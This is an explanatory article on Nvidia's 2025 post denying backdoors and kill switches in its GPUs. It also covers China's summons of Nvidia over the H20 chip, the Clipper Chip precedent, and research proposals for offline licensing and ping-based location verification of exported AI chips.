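# Nvidia's "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." and the dispute over tracking AI chips

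## What the post said and what prompted it

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* is a short blog post by David Reber Jr., the American chip company's chief security officer, published on 5 August 2025. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips contain hidden means of access or remote shutdown, and argued that they never should. He wrote under pressure from both the US and China. US lawmakers wanted exported AI chips to have a way to show their location, and China's internet regulator had just summoned Nvidia over an allegation that outsiders could track one of its chips and shut it down remotely.

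### Chips, export controls and smuggling

The chips in dispute are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first built them to draw the images in video games, which requires many small calculations at once. Training and running AI models requires the same kind of arithmetic. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) described Nvidia as the dominant supplier of the processors behind services such as ChatGPT.

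Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of the most powerful of these chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these export controls. The reasons for them are partly military. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, warned that China would use American chips to train models that "power its military, censor its people, and undercut American innovation", as Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*.

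Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within these limits after the United States tightened its rules in late 2023. The chip is a weakened relative of the company's H100, which Nvidia may not sell in China. A group of Democratic senators nevertheless wrote that such chips gave China capabilities that Chinese chips could not. The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. According to Tang, Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* put the cost of the halt at roughly $8 billion in Nvidia's revenue forecast.

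Even when sales to a country are banned, chips can reach it through diversion, which means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user that the rules forbid. Diversion usually takes the form of smuggling. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cited a good deal of evidence to the contrary, including vendors who openly sold H100s at a market in Shenzhen and three men whom Singapore had charged with fraud. The largest figure came from a Financial Times investigation, which found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months through ports in Southeast Asia. Multiplying that figure by four would not give a reliable annual total, because smugglers respond to prices and to what the rules forbid.

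Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer how the chips are usually smuggled. A shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. A shipment may hold anywhere from a handful of chips to 10,000. BIS has few staff to trace these shipments, which explains the appeal of a chip that can help show where it is.

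### Four different controls

Much of the argument over Reber's post turns on four terms that politicians and reporters often run together.

A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal protections and that the owner does not know of or control. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, whether or not the owner knows it exists. Spyware is software that reports on a user or system without the user's knowledge and consent, and it leaves the machine running.

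Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. An inspector can do this by reading serial numbers off the racks in a data centre, which requires nothing inside the chip. A trusted server can also do it by timing a chip's signed reply, because the delay sets a maximum on how far away the chip can be.

Each of these can exist without the others, though engineers can combine them. Software that secretly sent a chip's position to the manufacturer would be spyware. If the manufacturer could then shut down any chip found in the wrong country, it would also have a kill switch. But a location check is none of the other three if the owner knows about it and agrees to it, and the chip keeps running whatever the result. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, defends them on the grounds that the owner would control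 the software and that a chip would keep working even after someone had moved it. This defence holds as long as the result doesn't trigger an automatic penalty.

### The summons in Beijing

Chinese officials warned about foreign hardware before they singled out Nvidia. On 21 July 2025 the Ministry of State Security posted a notice on WeChat, China's main messaging app, warning that manufacturers might use backdoors in foreign chips, devices and software to turn on microphones or collect files. In its AI Action Plan, published the same week, the White House recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips to make sure they were not in "countries of concern".

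On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to the translation of its notice in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. It also said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking and location features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was "already mature". It therefore required the company to explain the H20's "vulnerabilities and backdoors" and submit supporting material.

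It published no evidence, and the notice did not name the experts, describe a flaw or report a test on an H20. Its reasoning also has a gap, because a company may have mastered a technology without putting it into a particular product. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, was "skeptical" and pointed to the lack of detail, according to a remark quoted in a reader's comment on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Another reader asked how a GPU inside a server would receive an order to shut down when it does not handle the server's networking.

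Geopolitechs explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty, and that a company could be fined at most 500,000 yuan, a trivial sum for Nvidia. Nvidia had more to fear from a formal cybersecurity review. The regulator had opened one into Micron, an American maker of memory chips, in March 2023, and Micron failed it within two months. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to drop Micron's products, and many private firms grew wary of them.

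Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 1 August Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* (2025) reported a People's Daily commentary that demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese journalism, later showed that the commentary had never run in the newspaper. A young editor had posted it, with a chatty video, to the paper's WeChat commentary account. A WeChat post commits the Party leadership to much less than an article in the printed paper, which signals the leadership's views. The China Media Project read the post as an attack-dog tactic that foreign outlets amplified by mistaking it for a printed commentary.

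Five days after Reber's post, Yuyuantiantan, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a longer attack. *Yuyuan Tan* (2025) described how someone could build a backdoor into an H20. A circuit in the chip's power management module could cut the current after 500 hours of use, or at a given temperature or voltage. Altered start-up firmware could check the chip's location and stop it from booting. An update to CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers rely on, could activate a hidden function. The article reports no instance of any of these.

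The article suggests where the regulator's "experts" may have come from. It cites Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who had helped to introduce the location bill, as saying that the technology is ready. It also cites a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which found that leading chips already have many of the functions that such controls would need. Beijing presented these statements about what is feasible as revelations about what Nvidia had done.

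Apart from security, the article complained that the H20 had about 20 per cent of the H100's computing power and wasted electricity. It concluded that customers could choose not to buy the chip.

### What happened to Nvidia's sales

Officials were giving companies similar advice in private. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that the authorities had been sending notices for some weeks discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. H20 sales collapsed to about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. That was about 0.1 per cent of the $51.2 billion that Nvidia's data centre business took in that quarter.

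It is hard to say how much of the collapse the backdoor allegation explains. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and American officials had publicly belittled the H20 as a fourth-rate product just as Nvidia was trying to sell it. Later events suggest that industrial policy mattered at least as much as fear of remote shutdown. In January 2026 Washington opened the way to sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries arrived in August. Several large internet companies obtained about 10,000 each. Beijing would be unlikely to have licensed these imports if it were convinced that Nvidia built kill switches into its chips.

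AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported on 18 November that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October and had then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. Beijing, intent on reducing its dependence on American technology, had withheld approval for large-scale imports, so about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

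### The post itself

Reber's background is in security management. Nvidia's *Posts by David Reber Jr* lists earlier jobs at the software companies Nutanix and Frame, and more than ten years of technology and security work for the US government. Nvidia published his post in English and Chinese.

He begins by listing uses of GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. The list reminds readers what would stop working if the chips did. He then says that some "pundits and policymakers" want hardware kill switches or built-in controls that can disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent", and that some people suspect these already exist. He answers that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors".

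Four headed sections follow. In the first, on "hard-coded, single-point controls", Reber argues that any such control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". In the second, he draws a lesson from the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the American government. In the third, he distinguishes optional software that the user controls, such as a smartphone's "find my phone" feature, from switches wired into hardware, and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake. In the last, he appeals to policymakers of both parties and ends with the denial that gives the post its title.

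Reber says Nvidia's chips do not and should not have backdoors or kill switches. The body of the post argues that they should not, but Reber offers only Nvidia's word that millions of chips do not have them. He praises "independent validation" as part of good security, but cites no audit and does not invite one. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, made this complaint about Nvidia's denials, according to Chinascope, which also mentions technical audits, code reviews and third-party checks as ways to build trust.

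Outsiders could partly test Reber's factual claim. A customer can record everything a server sends and receives and look for unexplained traffic. Researchers can take firmware apart, or grind a chip down layer by layer and compare it with another. These methods could reveal a backdoor or kill switch without fully ruling one out. A timer of the kind Yuyuantiantan imagined would send no traffic and do nothing until the day it fired. To get much closer to proof, an examiner would need the chip's design files and its firmware source code, which Nvidia would have to supply. Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia's commercial incentives give the denial some further support, since a single confirmed backdoor would ruin the company's sales far beyond China.

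The denial is also narrower than the accusation. The Chinese regulator had alleged two capabilities, tracking and remote shutdown. Reber flatly denies remote shutdown, but his only answer on tracking is the word "spyware", which he uses in the title and closing lines without defining or discussing it. If spyware means reporting without the user's knowledge and consent, a chip that can report its position to a willing owner is consistent with everything in the post.

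### A rejection of tracking?

Reber does not mention China, the H20 or the summons. He also does not mention location verification or the Chip Security Act, the bill that Foster and others had introduced in May 2025 to require exported chips to help detect smuggling. The closest he comes to location verification is "Find my phone", which he mentions only to deny that it is a model for a kill switch.

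Reporters drew different conclusions about what the post left unsaid. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) took it as reassurance for Chinese regulators and the public, while most others saw a message to Washington. Reuters' headline, *Nvidia reiterates its chips have no backdoors, urges US against location verification*, attributed to the company a position that the post does not state. Tom's Hardware likewise wrote that Nvidia had urged policymakers to give up "hardware-level tracking".

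Readers had reasons to connect the post with location verification. The White House and both houses of Congress had actually proposed it, as Reuters noted, so a reader wondering which policymakers Reber meant would think of those proposals first. The bill also left room for further security measures, possibly including remote kill switches, according to the report excerpted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. The Chinese notice had already treated tracking and shutdown as a single danger, and Nvidia had an interest in defeating both. Transformer pointed out that timing-based location checks need neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but that Nvidia had the same worry about tracking as about backdoors and kill switches, a loss of trust among foreign customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies had asked Congress in July to reconsider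 the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements.

The press reading was thus a sensible guess at what Nvidia wanted, but it got Reber's argument wrong. Supporters of location checks noticed, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quoted him in their favour: "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors." The quotation omits the word "optional", which Reber had written before "software features". A check required by law is not optional for the manufacturer, even if it leaves the owner some choice. His wording therefore gave Nvidia grounds to oppose a mandate while leaving it free to offer customers its own location software, as it later did.

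## The argument against hidden access and remote shutdown

Although Reber's wording leaves room for optional location software, most of Nvidia's post argues against built-in controls such as remote shutdown. Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. A built-in override is a single point of failure. Whoever gains control of it gets past every other protection at once.
2. Hostile actors will look for the override, and some will find it.
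3. A flaw in a chip's circuitry is permanent, because the manufacturer cannot remove it from chips it has already sold.
4. Customers who suspect an override stop trusting the product, and perhaps American technology in general.
5. Therefore no chip should have one.

The four premises describe drawbacks. To reach his conclusion, Reber also needs to show that no benefit could outweigh them, but he says little about this beyond remarking that governments have "many tools" to protect their countries. Someone who expects smuggled chips to be used to train a very dangerous AI model could accept all four premises and still want a kill switch.

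Reber bases the first premise on "defense in depth", the practice of layering safeguards so that no single failure can compromise a system. A data centre might combine a firewall, encrypted storage and signed firmware, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. But a remote shutdown command has to work even when the chip's owner wants to block it, so the other layers must let it through. An attacker who steals the key that authorises the command can therefore bypass those layers.

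His example of how companies should treat hardware flaws is Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed in January 2018. Modern processors save time by predicting which instructions come next and running them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result but leaves traces in its fast memory, and a malicious program could use those traces to work out passwords and other data it wasn't allowed to read. The Computing Community Consortium's *Mechanism Design for Improving Hardware Security Workshop Report* cites the two vulnerabilities to show how devastating hardware attacks can be.

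The example shows that a hardware weakness is dangerous even when nobody intended it. It gives less support to the premise about permanence, since software patches removed much of the danger, though they also reduced speed. Reber also says that until recently everyone agreed that companies should fix vulnerabilities, not create them. His next example is a built-in means of access that the US government proposed in 1993.

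### The Clipper Chip

In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted phone calls. The US government feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed the Clipper Chip to replace the device's encryption. AT&T agreed to use the chip, and the government agreed to buy many of the new devices. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, tells the story in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). He explains that the government also had leverage over other manufacturers. US law treated encryption products as munitions, so companies needed a special licence to export them, but they could export products containing Clipper freely.

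The scheme was called key escrow because the government would keep copies of the keys in reserve. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two separate escrow agencies each held one share of that key, and neither share was enough alone.

At the start of a call, the two chips established a new 80-bit session key. They used it to encrypt the conversation with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed and kept secret. Each chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, which contained the chip's serial number (32 bits), the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits) and a checksum (16 bits). The checksum, a short number computed from other data, let the receiving chip detect errors or forgeries. Each chip encrypted its whole LEAF with another key, which was common to all the chips. The receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had a LEAF that passed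 the check.

Police with a warrant would record the call along with its LEAF. They would decrypt the LEAF with the common key, read the serial number and send it to both agencies. They would then combine the agencies' two shares to get the unit key, use it to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call.

Blaze wondered what stopped users from sending a fake LEAF. He experimented on samples of Tessera, a plug-in computer card with a version of the same chip, which the NSA had let him take home, and published the results as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994). The receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. It could test only the 16-bit checksum, which has 2^16, or 65,536, possible values, so about one random string in 65,536 would pass. A user could try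 made-up fields on their own chip until it accepted one, then send it. The call would go through, but the police would recover nothing useful from the field. Each extra bit in the checksum would have doubled the work of forging a field. Blaze judged the 16-bit search a very low barrier even in 1993.

AT&T replied that its phones were safer than the card because their users could not access the LEAF, according to an article in the archive of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The government's standards agency, NIST (1994), said that the design had met its basic objective and that private use was "strictly voluntary".

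Reber writes that researchers found flaws that could let malicious parties "tamper with the software". This describes Blaze's finding poorly. The flaw let two users keep the strong cipher while blocking government access, and it gave outsiders no way to listen to anyone's calls.

Blaze does not think the flaw killed Clipper either. Software was beginning to encrypt messages at almost no cost, while Clipper required buyers to pay for special hardware, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000. Buyers also had to trust a secret cipher and a growing database of keys that any spy would want to steal. Criminals had little reason to use a system the government had announced it could decrypt. AT&T was the only company to release a full product, and by the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed its export rules.

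Clipper's history therefore supports Reber's premise about trust better than his premise about attackers. Even on trust, an important difference is that Nvidia's customers have fewer alternatives than Clipper's, who could turn to cheap software that did the same job. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* points out that Chinese manufacturers could not meet world demand for AI chips in 2025.

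### Testing the comparisons

A location check does not give the government access to the content of messages, as Clipper did, or give anyone power over a machine, as a kill switch does.

A central key would be at least as dangerous in a kill switch as it was in Clipper. Someone who stole Clipper's key database would still have had to intercept each call before decrypting it, whereas a stolen shutdown key might be enough to stop thousands of machines at once. A manufacturer could fix the flaw with an update if it were in the firmware, but not if it were in the circuitry.

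Much less of the argument applies to a location check. An intruder in the system could at most learn roughly where chips are or falsify the results. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the label "Clipper Chip 2.0" on similar grounds, saying that a location check needs no new hardware and cannot reveal what a chip is computing, and that companies would run it themselves. Two of Reber's worries still apply. Any extra software that communicates with outside servers may have bugs that an attacker can use, and a foreign customer may distrust a chip that reports to an American company, however little it reports.

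Reber's target shifts during the post. He starts with controls that work without the user's "knowledge and consent", then says that no "secret backdoor" can be good, and finishes by opposing every hardwired kill switch. The word "secret" makes the argument easier to accept, since even advocates of on-chip controls reject hidden ones. Publishing a design removes some of the danger, because customers can refuse to buy the product and outside experts can look for mistakes, whereas Blaze had to experiment to learn how the LEAF behaved. But publication doesn't remove the master key. Everyone knew that Clipper gave the government access, and most of the reasons it failed would have remained if the NSA had published every detail. A publicly specified kill switch would likewise still be a single point of failure, even though it wouldn't deceive its users.

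Reber contrasts "find my phone" with a kill switch, and the user's control matters much more to that contrast than whether the feature is in software or hardware. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, a hardware module that lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run on an iPhone. The module helps deter theft, and customers accept it.

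The comparison with phones helps supporters of chip controls less than it appears to. Phone tracking helps an owner recover a phone from a thief, but with a smuggled GPU the adversary is the person who owns and operates it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much chip security aims to protect users' privacy, whereas these controls must treat users as possible attackers. A critical blog post by struct (2024) likens the proposals to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games to restrict what buyers can do with them.

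Reber's analogy of a car dealer who controls the parking brake fairly describes a manufacturer that can shut down a chip at will. It doesn't describe a location check, which would tell the dealer which country the car was in without giving him control of the brake. Customers already accept a mild form of manufacturer control. Through a service called Intel On Demand, Intel sells licences that unlock functions already present in its processors. Buyers know the terms before they pay, and without a licence they lose only certain functions.

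### What researchers have proposed

Most of the proposals come from compute governance, the field that studies how to regulate AI through the chips and data centres it runs on. Its researchers use the term "hardware-enabled mechanism" for a feature in or tied to a chip that helps enforce or verify rules about how the chip is used. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) counts 20 mechanisms for governing AI at the hardware level, some of which need only a cloud company's billing records. The mechanisms differ greatly in how much power they give an outsider.

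A location report reveals the least, since it tells an outsider only roughly where a chip is. Workload verification reveals more. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a protected region whose contents the machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. A company could use it to prove how much computation or which data it had used to train a model, without handing over the model or the data. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) recommends this kind of proof and says it needs neither secret monitoring nor "insecure 'back doors'".

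Other designs restrict what the owner can do. One would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Each chip would work normally, but the owner could not connect enough of them to train the most advanced models. A more general design adds a separate "guarantee processor", which *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes as making verifiable claims about a chip's past and future behaviour. Ansari notes that putting all enforcement in one such processor makes it easier to protect physically but creates "a single point of failure", which is also Reber's objection.

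The most powerful mechanism is offline licensing, in which a chip slows down or stops unless it has a valid licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide it into three parts, following earlier work at the research organisation RAND. A licence is a signed digital permit for a set amount of computing. A meter in the chip counts the work done, for example in clock cycles. When the allowance runs out, a throttle slows or stops the chip until the owner gets another licence. The signature prevents forgery, and a serial number and device number in each licence prevent owners from using it twice or on another chip.

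*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) takes the idea furthest. It proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" throughout each chip, each controlling a simple operation the chip needs. A block generates a random number and waits for a licence signed for that exact number. The licence adds to the block's allowance, each operation subtracts from it, and the block stops working when the allowance reaches zero. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100.

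The chip stops when it does not receive permission to run, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded or has no internet connection. Schneier's reader asked how a shutdown order would reach a GPU, and with this design none has to. The design also requires no hidden channel, and the owner would certainly notice it.

The CNAS report does not advocate "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and says that offline licensing does not imply one. The difference is real but small, because whoever issues the licences can still stop a chip once its current licence runs out, by refusing the next one. A licence that an outsider can withhold is therefore a delayed kill switch. The delay gives owners time to react if someone attacks or misuses the licensing service. Petrie suggests licences that last for days. In his main design, however, the licensed allowance returns to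 zero whenever the chip loses power, so a power cut while the licensing service was down would leave chips idle at once.

A licensing scheme doesn't have to give the outsider a veto. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) mentions an arrangement in which the verifier can only see what happens.

### The case for remote shutdown and the reply to it

Supporters of licensing cite both catastrophic risks and commercial benefits. They argue that a smuggled chip that will soon stop working is worth little, so the United States could allow sales to countries where smuggling is common instead of banning them. In its research on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, RAND looked for technical features that would justify exempting some chips from export controls. Such exemptions would give Nvidia more customers. Licences would also force owners to install security updates.

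The catastrophic case concerns AI systems that do not yet exist. Petrie imagines a leading laboratory discovering that a common way of building AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. By then, the chips would already be in data centres around the world. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button" that governments or international bodies could press even then.

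For a government that controls a data centre, unplugging it is simpler than switching off the chips remotely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unplugging as a form of emergency shutdown, which outsiders could check from the site's power use or with thermal imaging. A switch inside the chip is most useful when the people on site will not cooperate, but they are also the people most likely to tamper with it.

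The researchers acknowledge this difficulty. CNAS says that companies must strengthen existing security features before anyone relies on them against determined opponents, which it estimates would take leading firms 18 months to four years. It recommends prizes for finding flaws and a gradual introduction, starting where attackers have the least to gain. CNAS also notes that Nvidia excluded "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats that the H100's generation of chips should withstand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the problems of on-chip verification "severe, unsolved". Ansari finds that hardware enforcement is among the least mature mechanisms, and would settle for chips that show evidence of tampering, since tamper-proof chips are unrealistic.

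Petrie also answers the charge that the control creates a single point of failure. To use a chip without permission, an attacker would have to defeat most of its thousands of blocks without damaging the chip. This redundancy doesn't prevent abuse of the control, because whoever holds the signing keys controls all the blocks. Petrie would therefore require several independent parties to approve each licence, use different keys for different batches of chips, and keep backups in several places. He concedes that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the keys, the chips would stop for good, and that a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate users from using their chips.

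Nvidia's best reply begins with these concessions. Honest customers would bear the risk of an outage from the first day, while a well-funded smuggler might find a way around the lock. A foreign government would also have to believe that the control does only what its designers say. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique can adequately protect a chip's integrity from design through manufacturing, and it recommends several layers of protection, the same principle that Reber invokes. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, asks whether the milder measures in the Chip Security Act would preserve global trust in American technology, a question that is much harder to answer for a kill switch.

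Foreign buyers also have reason to fear that a modest control will grow. CNAS counts it as an advantage that once the features are in the chips "they need not be used immediately". To a buyer in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur, that means Washington could decide to use them later. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could help governments find chips in forbidden countries and deactivate them. Nvidia can therefore worry that location checks would lead to kill switches, even if a location check is not itself a kill switch.

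These are good reasons not to require shutdown controls on chips sold in the next few years, but they give weaker support to Reber's claim that such controls are "always" a bad idea. His opening list of CT scanners and casino machines exaggerates the stakes, because CNAS would apply the mechanisms mainly to specialised data-centre chips. In its later paper, CNAS asks the government to fund research into which mechanisms could be made safe, but does not ask for a shutdown mandate. It also acknowledges that some of the mechanisms it favours may prove useless or harmful.

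## How a chip's location can be checked from afar

Offline licensing would need stronger security than today's chips have. Ping-based location verification, the location check that researchers discuss most, relies mainly on advanced AI chips' existing ability to prove their identity with a cryptographic signature. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024) found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap.

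### Timing a signed reply

A check has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location, which researchers call a landmark, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key held in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number is new.
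4. The server reads the elapsed time from its own clock and converts it into a maximum distance.

The conversion is

distance ≤ (signal speed × round-trip time) ÷ 2

The division by two is there because the signal has to travel both ways.

Suppose an owner says that a chip is in Singapore, and a landmark there receives the chip's signed reply after 5 milliseconds (ms). Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per ms, so a signal can cover 1,000 km in that time. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so the chip is at most 500 km away. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 ms.

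Light travels about 300 km per millisecond through empty space, faster than through glass, and the blog post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* uses this speed as the hard limit. At that speed, the 5 ms reply puts the chip within 750 km, which still rules out Shenzhen.

A slow reply proves much less. If the reply took 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Shenzhen. But the chip could also be in Singapore, behind a congested network or a cable that takes a long detour. The time the chip spends signing its reply also makes it seem farther away. A design note with no named author, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, therefore suggests pinging about 20 times in a row, keeping the fastest reply, and flagging a chip only if suspicious readings continue for hours or days. An owner who deliberately slowed the replies would only enlarge the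 area where the chip might be, and Dorsey (2026) argues in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that an unusually large area would itself look suspicious.

Even a fast reply may leave several countries possible. A 500 km radius around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur, the Malaysian capital, about 300 km away. A 1 ms reply to a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur would put the chip within 100 km of that city and so in Malaysia. Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, is harder to tell apart from Singapore, because an extra 20 km of fibre adds only 0.2 ms to the round trip, and ordinary variation in network traffic can easily hide that.

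Engineers can narrow the area further if they accept some errors. They know the distances between landmarks, so they can send pings between them to measure how delay relates to distance on real networks. The design note would set the distance limit so that about 95 per cent of past readings fall within it. About one reading in twenty would then make a chip seem closer than it is, which is another reason to repeat the measurement.

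### What the method needs and reveals

The signature identifies the chip only as long as the key stays inside the chip. Nvidia says it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture and never exposes the key to software or the host machine. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might still extract such a key, and propose recognising chips by their physical characteristics instead.

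The method also needs landmarks near the chips and a network connection. Most GPUs cannot run the exchange on their own, so the server's main processor has to pass the messages along without being able to sign them. Firewalls normally block pings from outside, so the owner has to let them in.

A smuggler has no reason to do that, and a chip in a shipping crate can't answer at all. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) note in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method reveals little between export and installation, when smugglers usually divert chips. A smuggled chip will therefore often never answer. An honest owner's chip may also fail to answer, because it is broken, in storage or in an air-gapped data centre (one with no outside network connection).

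In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, described the system as a way of sorting chips. It identifies those that are very likely where they should be, so that investigators can concentrate on the others. Fist said BIS "has no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Sorting them requires an up-to-date record of where each chip belongs, including after a resale.

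A successful ping shows which chip responded, that it was switched on, and roughly where it was, but not who was using it. This matters because a company in China can rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia without moving any hardware.

The owner does not have to reveal even a chip's approximate location. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a chip with a secure processor that would measure its own distance from the landmarks and prove only that it was in a permitted area. CNAS (2025) likewise recommended software that would let owners prove a chip is not in China. However, a landmark very close to a chip could locate it quite precisely.

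### Satellites, inspectors and paperwork

GPS gives a far more exact position than a ping. But AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that satellite signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre. They are also easier to fake than a timed reply, and owners would have to install antennas. The design note suggests adding satellite positioning near sensitive borders, using cryptographically authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites.

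On-site inspection works even when a chip is offline, and inspectors need to check only a random sample. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective but would reserve it for risky exports because it takes so much staff time.

Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the group set out non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial numbers in place of servers it had already shipped. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment runs, and they consider a signed reply from a powered-on chip stronger evidence than a serial number.

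Owners' declarations and shipping documents are easy to collect and to forge. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. The paperwork still helps because inspections and landmark measurements can only check a chip's location against one that somebody has recorded.

They also consider a cheaper inspection method, in which BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty GPUs. One study they cite found that a supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45 per cent of its A100 and H100 GPUs each year. They rate this method as highly effective, but researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think it is not secure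 enough.

### Evidence on feasibility

The CSET researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published the most thorough comparison in September 2026. *Tracking AI Chips* judges each method by whether outsiders can verify its results, how accurate it is, how secure it is, and whether regulators can repeat it. It covers pings, inspections (in person, by mail and by video), inventory software, GPS, and methods that infer a chip's location from the networks it connects to. Only pings and in-person inspections met all four criteria.

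To compare the cost of pings and inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each method would detect. Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. This strongly supports pings as the cheaper way to screen large numbers of chips. But the simulation depends on assumptions about smugglers, and investigators know about smugglers only from the cases they have detected. Feldgoise also says nobody can know exactly how much smuggling the checks would deter.

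CSET recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on the leads it produces. But CSET expects a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and says the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. It would let companies try different methods first and have BIS decide later whether to require a particular one.

Prototypes have run on the H100, which Nvidia already sells in large numbers. Transformer reports that one demonstration used ordinary Google Cloud servers as landmarks, so a full system might not need its own data centres. IAPS estimated that global coverage would take 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Developing the firmware would cost less than another $1 million. These are small sums for Nvidia, but they don't include paying investigators to follow up suspicious results.

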